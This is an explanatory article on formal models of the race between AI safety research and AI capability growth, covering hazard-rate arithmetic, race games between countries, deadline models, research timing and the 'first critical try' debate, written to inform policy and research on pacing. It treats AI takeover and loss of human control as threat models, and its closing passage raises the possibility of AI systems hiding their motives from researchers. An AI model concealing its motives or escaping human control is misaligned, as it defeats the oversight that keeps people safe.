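# Formal Models of the Race between AI Safety Progress and AI Capability Progress

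## What a model of the race between safety and capability contains

Formal models of the race between AI safety and AI capability use mathematics to describe two kinds of progress that move at different speeds. Capability is the power of the most advanced AI systems, expressed as a single number that rises over time. Safety knowledge is the methods and understanding that make AI of a given power less dangerous. Economists, game theorists and AI researchers build these models to study how the chance of a catastrophe changes when safety research speeds up, capability research slows down, or all technology speeds up together.

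The question goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, but that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He gave the name "differential technological development" to the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies, such as vaccines against biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, to come early because he thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it would help them against other dangers.

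The speed of AI development became a policy question in 2026. In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, listed four ways for the US government to make companies develop AI more slowly than they could, from a temporary pause to a legal ceiling on each company's monthly risk. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", but not for a halt. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Also that day, the former Trump official David Sacks and others raised the standard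 objection that slowing down lets a country's less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei had already conceded part of this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

Both sides were arguing about how much safety a month of delay adds and how many months of delay a country can tolerate. A model is a way to write these quantities down and calculate what follows from them.

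### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, presents a model whose parts are typical. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan derives the path between them from the computing power that a company puts into capability research and the help that its own AI gives to that research, which makes progress self-reinforcing. Some other modellers simply assume a path.

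More computing power speeds up research, but not proportionally. Economists describe the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another. With an elasticity of one half, a company needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. This limits how much a regulator can slow research by restricting computing power. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a company that halves the share of its computing power it gives to capability research. The speed of that research falls to 1/√2 of its old value, or about 71 percent.

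Safety knowledge accumulates through research, and what researchers learned last year keeps protecting people from next year's systems. That makes early research valuable, provided that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Gan assumes in his main results that they do, then checks how much those results weaken if they do not.

Capability and safety knowledge meet in the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A simple version is

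hazard rate = h(F) × e^(−S)

where F is capability, S is safety knowledge, and h(F) is the danger that AI of capability F would pose if S were zero. The constant e is about 2.718. Each addition of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard, so S measures protection and not the number of papers or the money spent.

In the simplest version of the race, suppose that growing capability doubles the hazard h every six months. If safety research halves the hazard every six months, it stays level. If each halving takes nine months, the hazard doubles every year and a half, even though safety knowledge keeps growing.

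A modeller also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) has a longer list, which includes misuse by whoever controls a very powerful AI and a war that one country starts to stop another from building one. A slower pace may reduce one of these dangers without changing another, so probabilities from two models are comparable only if both use the same definition of catastrophe.

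### From hazard to probability

Hazard rates add up over time. Their sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the earlier months went well. A hazard rate can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability. For example, a rate of 2 a month for one month gives a probability of about 86 percent.

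The gap between the cumulative hazard H and the probability P widens as the danger grows. The AI Futures Project used 75 percent as an illustrative probability for development at full speed. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, because e^(−ln 4) is one quarter. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers the probability from 11 percent to just under 6, a reduction of nearly half. The same proportional reduction in hazard therefore removes a smaller share of the probability when the danger is high, although in these examples it removes many more percentage points.

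Hazards from separate sources also add up. The AI Futures Project gave a risk of 1 percent a month for each company as an example of a legal ceiling. Three companies that stay at that ceiling for a year produce a combined cumulative hazard of 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent.

### State risk and step risk

Slowing down changes the cumulative hazard even if nobody learns anything in the extra time. Modellers work out by how much using a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, an AI system has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Step risk, which many authors call transition risk, comes from each advance, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. Step risk depends on how far the technology advances, not on how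 long the advance takes.

Gan compares the two kinds of risk to those of a mountain expedition, which faces storms for each day spent high up and cliffs for each stretch climbed. A party that takes twice as long over the same route faces twice as many storms but no more cliffs.

An example with invented numbers shows how a slowdown can affect risk. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard totals 0.10 over the whole advance. A developer that completes the advance in 12 months faces a cumulative hazard of 0.22, which is a probability of 20 percent. One that takes 24 months faces 0.34, or 29 percent. The slowdown therefore raises the probability unless researchers use the extra year to reduce the hazard. If they halve the 24-month total, it falls to 0.17 and the probability falls to 16 percent. A cut of about 35 percent would bring the risk back to its 12-month level.

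The same arithmetic can also be used to argue for speeding up all technology. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk. It lasts until somebody can deflect asteroids, so developing that ability sooner shortens the exposure. If such risks are high enough now, faster technological progress lowers the total risk. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2002 when he hoped for an early superintelligence. He treated AI as a step risk, which people must face at some point, and the other dangers as state risks that superintelligence could help end sooner.

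Gan's model assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. A company that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so its total risk from those steps is the same. But developers in a hurry may test less and notice fewer problems. Gan acknowledges that if the monthly hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, a company that rushed to catch up after a pause could add risk.

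### Who chooses, and with what goal

A model also needs a decision-maker with a goal. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggested maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He counted a failure to develop technological civilisation as an existential disaster too, so this goal does not favour halting progress permanently. But under this goal, a delay of any length matters only because of the risks people face while they wait. Most modellers therefore include a competing consideration. Growth economists weigh safety against consumption. In Gan's paper on the allocation of computing power, a regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, subject to a limit on the services that customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months in reaching any level of capability.

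That regulator is what economists call a planner, a single decision-maker who sets the policy for everyone in the model. Gan's planner faces a rival, but the rival makes no choices and appears only as the 12-month limit. In a game, several actors make choices, each with its own goal, and what each one gets depends on what the others do. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same hazard arithmetic in a game between competing AI companies.

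To solve a game, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example with two countries, A and B, that can each race to build very powerful AI or hold back. Each country prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
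| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each country 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. A planner in charge of both countries would have them both hold back. The difference, 1 for each country, measures what an enforceable agreement would be worth.

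Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this table to dispute it. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also hit the winner, and that victory may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. The game's conclusions are only as reliable as its ranking of outcomes, and a small change to reflect these objections alters the result. If the payoff for a country that races alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, neither country gains by breaking away when both hold back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 0. The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do, which fits their concession that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

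### Showing a mechanism and making a forecast

Some of the conclusions above don't depend on the particular numbers chosen. For example, a slowdown that teaches nobody anything and lengthens the time spent at every level of capability adds state risk whenever the state hazard is positive. The 29 percent figure, however, was calculated from invented numbers. Models of this race are mostly useful for the first kind of conclusion, showing a mechanism and the conditions under which it works. To forecast the probability of a catastrophe, a modeller would also need measured inputs.

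The most important input is how far a month of safety research lowers the hazard, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it. He fits his own numerical scenario to the AI Futures Project's figures, which the group offered "for the sake of example", and he describes the resulting magnitudes as judgments, not estimates. His algebra does not depend on these numbers, and his percentages are not meant as predictions.

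The latest disagreement about pacing involves the same missing number, the rate at which safety knowledge grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that include speed limits on AI self-improvement, and wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The two could accept the same equations and still disagree about pacing because they differ over how fast safety knowledge grows. If the leading country stopped completely, its lead would last roughly 12 months by the AI Futures Project's estimate, which Gan uses for his deadline. The year or two that Amodei hoped for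 in September is at the limit of that lead, and Lifland's many years far exceed it.

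## Modelling safety research against a capability deadline

A deadline model reduces the race to two dates. Safety research finishes at time T_S, when researchers know how to make a dangerously powerful AI safe. Dangerous capability arrives at time T_C, when some developer can build that AI. Nobody knows either date, so modellers treat both as random. The outcome is good if T_S comes before T_C and catastrophic otherwise, with no credit for partial success.

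Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) gave an early, informal version of this model. FAI, or "friendly AI", means a superintelligence with goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky thought that humanity's prospects depend essentially on "a race between Friendly AI and unFriendly AI", and he would have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

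### The constant-rate case

Suppose safety research has the same chance, a, of finishing in each year that it remains unfinished, and dangerous capability has a corresponding chance, b, of arriving. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, safety research takes 20 years on average and dangerous capability takes 10.

The chance that neither has finished by time t is e^(−(a+b)t). If neither has, safety finishes in the next short interval dt with probability a × dt. Multiplying these and adding up over all times gives the probability that safety comes first:

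P = ∫ a e^(−(a+b)t) dt = a / (a + b), with t running from 0 to infinity

In the example, P is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Doubling the safety rate makes it 0.10/0.20, or one half. Halving the capability rate makes it 0.05/0.10, also one half, and doing both makes it two thirds. P depends only on the ratio of a to b. As one commenter pointed out under Yudkowsky's essay, anything that speeds up both kinds of research by the same proportion brings the result sooner but does not change the odds.

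For a small proportional change in the safety rate, the gain is

a × dP/da = ab / (a + b)² = P(1 − P)

Speeding up safety research by a small percentage raises the chance of success, P, most when the race is even (P = 1/2). If safety research becomes 10 percent faster, P rises by 2.4 percentage points from a starting value of 50 percent, by 2.2 from 33 percent and by only 0.5 from 5 percent. Dividing the capability rate by 1.1 has the same effect. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5 percent therefore needs a very large change in one of the rates to raise it substantially.

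### A year saved and a year of delay

The effects of policies are often measured in years instead of percentages. Safety wins if T_C − T_S is positive. Finishing safety research a year earlier and delaying dangerous capability by a year each add one year to this difference. They therefore raise the probability that safety wins by the same amount, whatever the probabilities of the different dates, provided that neither change affects the other date. In the example, either one raises P from 33.3 to 36.6 percent. A year of delay gives safety researchers one year in which they cannot lose. They have a 4.9 percent chance of finishing in that year, and if they don't, they face the same odds as before.

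But nobody can shorten T_S directly. A funder can only pay for research, and the time that research saves depends on how much work the rest of the field is doing when the safety work is completed. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If safety effort grows at such a rate and the work is completed in ten years, the field will by then be doing between 2.6 and 9.3 times as much work each year as it does now. An extra year of work at today's scale would therefore bring completion forward by about four and a half months at the lower growth rate, and by less than six weeks at the higher one. Delaying the capability deadline by a year would still add a full year of research at the larger scale.

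Growth in effort alone does not make a late pause worth more than an early one. If effort depends only on the calendar, a one-year pause now and a one-year pause in a decade both push T_C back by a year, and safety researchers gain the same extra year at the end. *Slowing AI* discusses the common claim that time is worth more in "crunch time", shortly before developers deploy critical models. For a late pause to be worth more, research has to improve because strong models exist to study, or because people take the danger more seriously once they see it.

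Training also takes time. Suppose a programme will double the safety rate, but only after its students have studied the field for five years. In the constant-rate example, doubling the rate immediately would raise P from 33 to 50 percent. Doubling it after five years raises P to only 41 percent, because the students help only if neither side finishes before they graduate, which has a 47 percent chance. Such a programme becomes more valuable if capability is delayed and can become worthless if the deadline is shorter.

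### Research that people must do in sequence

Adding researchers does not always shorten safety research. Suppose a safety method needs three rounds of experiments, each lasting four years and building on the last. The method will take at least 12 years, however many researchers work on it. If dangerous capability is 13 years away, a decision that brings it two years closer means the method will not be ready in time, even if the same decision pays for ten times as many safety researchers.

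Yudkowsky used this idea to argue that slower economic growth might be good news. He expected friendly AI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another, whereas developers who did not care about safety could "cobble together lots of pieces" and rely more on computing power. Faster growth would then help capability more than safety. If it raises the capability rate in the example by 50 percent and the safety rate by 20 percent, P falls from 33 to 29 percent.

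Commenters disputed several steps of the argument. One thought it needed so many separate claims that their joint probability was below 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Another commenter noted that semiconductor research was already well funded and safety research was not, so extra money might still do more for safety. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argued for the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among themselves, which favours work that is hard to divide. This argument depends on growth helping people think and prepare faster, not only make and transport things faster. According to an answer to *Is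 AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, appears to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even when AI systems do the research, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the ability to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they must find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Capability research also has sequential steps, since parts of a training run must wait for earlier computations. This weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between capability and safety research.

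Trammell also notes that new copies of an AI researcher can start with identical knowledge and share their results without years of education, so the five-year training delay doesn't apply to them. The number of copies that can do useful work at once is still limited, and he says that people have barely studied how fast this limit rises. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If researchers ran this experiment on both a safety problem and a capability problem, they could test whether safety research is harder to divide.

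### Problems of unknown difficulty

A constant rate has the odd consequence that failure never changes the expected time to a solution. With a = 0.05, researchers expect to need 20 years at the start, and after ten years of failure they still expect to need another 20. For a problem that nobody has solved before, people may not know even the order of magnitude of the work required. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a model for such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

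In this model, spending D resources solves the problem completely and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D. As a rough test of deep uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggested that no tenfold range of difficulty should contain more than 30 percent of the probability. Beliefs that pass this test are spread widely on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. He approximated them by spreading the probability evenly on that scale between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could be necessary. The chance that a total effort z is enough is then

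P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the range runs from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, a factor of 1,000, each tenfold step holds 33 percent of the probability, so the range is slightly too narrow for the 30 percent test. A total of 1,000 researcher-years has a 33 percent chance of success, 2,000 has a 43 percent chance and 4,000 has a 53 percent chance, because every doubling adds ln 2/ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. The value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/z, where z is the total already completed. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.014 percentage points after the first 1,000 and a tenth of that after the first 10,000.

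Failure changes the estimate. If researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, they can rule out every difficulty below that, and doubling their total effort will solve the problem with probability ln 2/ln 100, or 15 percent. In this calculation, every failure counts as evidence that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who brainstorms approaches and cannot tell whether a failure came from a bad idea or a hard problem. Safety researchers are in a similar position when their favourite method fails.

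The logarithmic rule does not fit every problem. If a solution includes a large amount of routine work, small efforts achieve nothing. If people already know a slow but certain method, the chance of success jumps once they have the resources to use it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish, which takes about twice as much effort to remove if it is twice as big. Some problems have no solution, so Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt later extended the analysis from one problem to a research field of many problems.

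If the number of safety researchers is constant, the effort they complete before the deadline is their number multiplied by the years available. Doubling either the staff or the time therefore adds 10 points to P, compared with the 17 points that a doubling added in the constant-rate example. Delaying the deadline by a year adds 1.4 points after ten years of constant effort, but only 0.5 after 30. If effort has long been growing by 25 percent a year, the total grows at the same rate and every extra year adds 3.2 points.

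Gan fixes the deadline and asks how productive safety research must be to meet it. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and competition from a rival allows a delay of 12 more, so researchers have 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers must halve its hazard about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2. Research must therefore be at least 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, it would take more than 34 months and miss the deadline. The true minimum is higher because the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

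### When an hour of work is worth most

The models so far count an hour of research the same whenever it is done. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that its value could easily vary tenfold depending on the timing. Direct research done decades ahead suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Researchers may work on the wrong danger, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought such work might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

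Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing a field's direction prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens, and people who gain a skill early can use it for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Work that must be done in sequence also has to start early, though Ord was least sure of this, because his examples from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years. In 2014, when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, Ord advised building up the field first and leaving most of the direct research for later.

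This advice changes if the deadline might be close. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied his 1/z rule to an uncertain date. An extra hour of safety work adds much more if AI comes soon, because fewer other people will have worked on safety by then. He compared work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from small groups of colleagues. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much total effort. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

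That calculation leaves out the future work that today's work attracts. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a 1 percent increase in all the work done so far would keep the total 1 percent higher permanently. The result then depends on past effort, which his colleagues thought had been three times as large for the late case. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on the late case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Estimates of the ratio of total effort also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30. If that ratio is 1.4 instead of 10, the first model also favours the late case.

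Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) with a much closer deadline. His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have had without a deadline. He guesses that if someone's best project needs five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for the deadline. He also gives a reason to do direct research now: fewer people work on safety today than will later.

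The value of early research also depends on how it combines with later research by AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes two possibilities. Suppose that AI systems do 99 times as much safety research just before the deadline as people did before them. If the two amounts add up, the human work is 1 percent of the total, and leaving it out would lower P by about 0.15 percentage points in the logarithmic example. If early work instead multiplies what the AI systems achieve, for instance by giving them better questions, a 10 percent improvement in it raises the total by 10 percent and P by 1.4 percentage points.

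### Other dangers during the wait

A later deadline gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared these two effects in percentage points of risk per year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research (research on giving AI the goals its developers intend) would lower this by about one point. At that pace, alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

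Delay also prolongs exposure to state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics. Using figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put their total at about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than the gain from waiting. If these were the only other dangers, a delay of a thousand years would be acceptable. Step risks from other technologies, above all engineered pandemics, are much larger, totalling about 8 percent over a century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, still well below the gain of about one point from waiting. But these risks may not be spread evenly. If they are high or rising, Bostrom's argument for an early superintelligence may hold, and McAleese concluded that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise.

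McAleese recognised that easy discoveries run out, but guessed that growth in the field and more relevant experiments would roughly offset this and keep progress linear. McAleese added that progress has a steady average rate even if it is uneven. An average rate doesn't help in deciding whether to wait one more year, because that decision depends on what the next year adds. In the logarithmic example with constant effort, a year adds one point when the field has about 14 years of work behind it and half a point when it has 29.

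The 0.003 points also leave out the danger from AI already in use, because McAleese judged the systems of 2022 too weak to matter. If such systems now carried a state hazard of 0.1 percent a month, waiting a year would add about 1.2 points of risk and cancel the gain.

### More than one finish line

Yudkowsky used a single finish line because he hoped for a theory of "stable self-improvement", with which the first friendly AI would keep its goals while making itself more powerful, so nobody would have to solve the problem again. McAleese likewise assumed that an aligned superintelligence would pose no danger itself and could remove other dangers. But if developers build a series of increasingly powerful systems, each may need new safety methods, so having safety research ahead when the first dangerous system arrives would be necessary but not sufficient.

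*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes this objection in terms of time, arguing that developers need enough time "at each stage of AI development" to make the next stage safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing shortens every stage, so researchers should expect to have made less safety progress by the time AI reaches each level of capability, not only the last.

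Safety research can also lose its lead after the first dangerous system arrives. If it is two years ahead at that point, and each further year of capability progress creates a year and a half of new safety work, the lead shrinks by half a year every year and is gone after four years.

If each of n stages is a separate race that safety wins with probability P, safety wins them all with probability Pⁿ. Four stages at 90 percent each give 66 percent overall, and four at 50 percent give 6 percent. A small proportional speed-up of safety at every stage raises the overall probability in proportion to nPⁿ(1 − P), which is largest at P = n/(n + 1). With four stages, the gain peaks at 80 percent per stage, or 41 percent overall, so extra effort still adds most when the overall odds are fairly close to even.

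Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stages are independent, which they probably are not. A safe system at one stage can help researchers with the next, and if alignment is easy at one stage, it may well be easy at the others. If one unknown fact about alignment's difficulty decided all four races, the chance of winning them all would be 90 percent.

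## Choosing between a pass-or-fail and a graded measure of safety

The deadline models above treat safety research as either finished or unfinished, whereas in the hazard formula with e^(−S), every bit of progress lowers the hazard. The choice matters most when the risk is high. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 95 percent, a research programme that halves the hazard can be worth almost four times as much under a graded measure as under a pass-or-fail one.

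### Solved or unsolved

In a pass-or-fail model, safety research reduces risk only if it reaches a required level, and research beyond that level has no further effect. If people knew the level, they could say whether a research programme would remove all of the risk or none of it. Because they don't know it, the programme's value depends on the probability that research would reach the level with the programme but not without it.

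That chance depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose the programme halves the odds of falling short, as doubling the speed of safety research does in the constant-rate deadline model. A risk of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, then falls to 33 percent, or 1 to 2. A risk of 95 percent, or 19 to 1, falls only to 90 percent. At such a high risk, safety research will probably miss the required level by a wide margin, so one programme is unlikely to close the gap.

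### A safety threshold

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends up to a safety threshold, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Carlsmith names three ways to keep the frontier inside this range. Safety progress raises the threshold, risk evaluation estimates where the threshold and the frontier are, and capability restraint stops the frontier from passing the threshold.

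Carlsmith acknowledges that safe deployment is a matter of degree, so a modeller has to choose a standard. Suppose the standard is a 3 percent risk, and the hazard doubles with every six months of capability progress. A system with a 50 percent risk is then 27 months of progress beyond the threshold. If the programme raises the threshold by six months of progress, that system is still unacceptable, at 21 months beyond it, but a system with a 5 percent risk now meets the standard.

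Under a pass-or-fail measure, a developer already below the threshold can use extra safety work to run more capable AI at the same risk. Research that only locates the threshold also has value, because a developer that misjudges where it lies may cross it without noticing. Modellers can combine this measure with a graded one by assuming a hazard that starts only above the threshold.

### A stock that scales down the hazard

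In the graded measure, which Gan uses, each unit of safety knowledge, S, removes the most hazard when the most remains. The probability of catastrophe behaves differently. With a cumulative hazard H, a small increase in S lowers the probability at the rate

−dP/dS = H × e^(−H)

If the risk of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, a small percentage cut in H lowers the risk most when H = 1, which is a risk of 63 percent. At lower risks there is less hazard to remove, and at higher risks the remaining hazard would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. A programme that halves the hazard lowers the risk from P to 1 − √(1 − P), so a risk of 50 percent becomes 29 percent and a risk of 95 percent becomes 78 percent.

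Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has said that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). A millionfold reduction in risk takes about 20 halvings. Each halving counts as an improvement on a graded measure, but a regulator who used Russell's standard as a pass-or-fail threshold would reject the system until the last one.

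### A schedule of costs

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, asks how large the safety tax is at each level of capability. A safety tax is the extra burden of making AI safe, which can include developers' time, computing power and lost performance (LessWrong, *Alignment Tax*). Cotton-Barratt measures it as the ratio of total investment in safety to total investment in capability.

Some problems are "once-and-done". Engineers who have found a good error-correcting code can keep using it with little further investment. Others, such as computer security, are ongoing because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to have features of both, with a safety tax that climbs to a peak while researchers are learning how to make the technology safe and then settles at a permanent level. Safety work is most valuable if it lowers a high or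 sudden peak, because that is when developers are least likely to make the investment. Developers could agree fairly easily to a tax of 0.1 percent, but they would need very serious coordination if safety needed a thousand times as much investment as capability.

The programme's value then depends on what else developers could do. Suppose they can also halve the hazard by giving up 10 percent of a system's performance, as many times as they like. Reducing a 50 percent risk to 3 percent means giving up 38 percent of performance without the programme and 31 percent with it. If competition prevents developers from giving up more than a third, the programme makes the 3 percent target achievable. Developers starting from a 5 percent risk could meet the target without the programme, and those starting from 95 percent could not meet it even with the programme.

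| Effect of the programme | 5 percent initial risk | 50 percent initial risk | 95 percent initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail: risk afterwards | 2.6 percent | 33 percent | 90 percent |
| Safety threshold (3 percent risk): distance beyond it | 4.5 months to none | 27 months to 21 | 40 months to 34 |
| Graded stock: risk afterwards | 2.5 percent | 29 percent | 78 percent |
| Cost schedule: performance given up to reach 3 percent risk | 8 percent to none | 38 percent to 31 | 50 percent to 45 |

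Cotton-Barratt draws a separate cost curve for each level of risk, because "safety isn't a binary". If the curves lie close together, a little extra safety work takes a technology from dangerous to safe, so safety is almost pass-or-fail. He suggests the curves may be far apart for AI because people may have little idea how hard the problem is.

But being unsure whether AI meets a sharp safety requirement is different from facing a constant hazard. Suppose AI of a given capability has a 50 percent risk of catastrophe in its first year. If that risk reflects doubt about whether researchers have solved the safety problem, and a failure would show within the year, then surviving the year means they solved it, and the second year adds no risk. If the hazard is constant, the second year is as dangerous as the first, and the two-year risk is 75 percent. A year without catastrophe is therefore much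 more reassuring in a pass-or-fail model.

### One critical attempt

Yudkowsky has long argued that people get only one chance with superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he recalls that AI researchers used the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function, in neural networks for decades before they adopted a simpler one that works better. He expected people to go into the "first critical try" with methods as fragile as sigmoids, although he thought they could overcome each of the difficulties in a hundred years.

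The fullest recent version of this argument is Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer. Its engineers understood the physics and prepared for years, but they lost contact with the probe after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was an explosion of fuel vapours that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that tests on Earth had not reproduced. In another example, engineers could correct faults in the Viking 1 lander by sending software updates from Earth, but one update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers are in a similar position because they can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and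 must then apply what they learn to AI that could.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes Collier's claim, in a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky answers that continuous events can still happen too fast to respond to. In 1940, for example, German battalions came through the Ardennes forest one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between them.

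A critical attempt also differs from a deadline. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained, people who see an asteroid early enough can try to deflect it, learn from a failure and try again before it arrives. A shield close to the Earth, however, gets its first real test when the asteroid hits it. The deadline models in the previous section are like the deflection missions, because research can fail many times as long as it succeeds before the deadline. These models leave out the possibility that researchers wrongly think they have finished.

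None of this requires a pass-or-fail measure, since a hazard rate can also describe an irreversible event. The argument supports pass-or-fail only if most of what researchers learn from weak systems stops working on strong ones. The graded measure can express this as the share of S that carries over. Suppose research has made weak systems 1,000 times safer. If 90 percent of S carries over to much stronger systems, the research makes those systems about 500 times safer. The factor falls to about 32 if half of S carries over, and to about 2 if only a tenth does.

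Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and his critics is about this quantity. Paul Christiano accused him of confusing needing to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from earlier failures. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he doubts only whether people can learn enough. Commenting on the 2026 essay, the AI researcher Sam Marks called the disagreement quantitative and said the essay had not changed his view of how useful it is to work with weaker systems.

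### Failures that people survive

An irreversible failure can also be very unlikely. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could be poisoned. People also got the Moon landing right the first time by practising in similar situations with lower stakes. The one-attempt argument therefore needs a separate reason why such practice cannot teach enough about AI, such as the possibility that AI systems will actively hide their motives.

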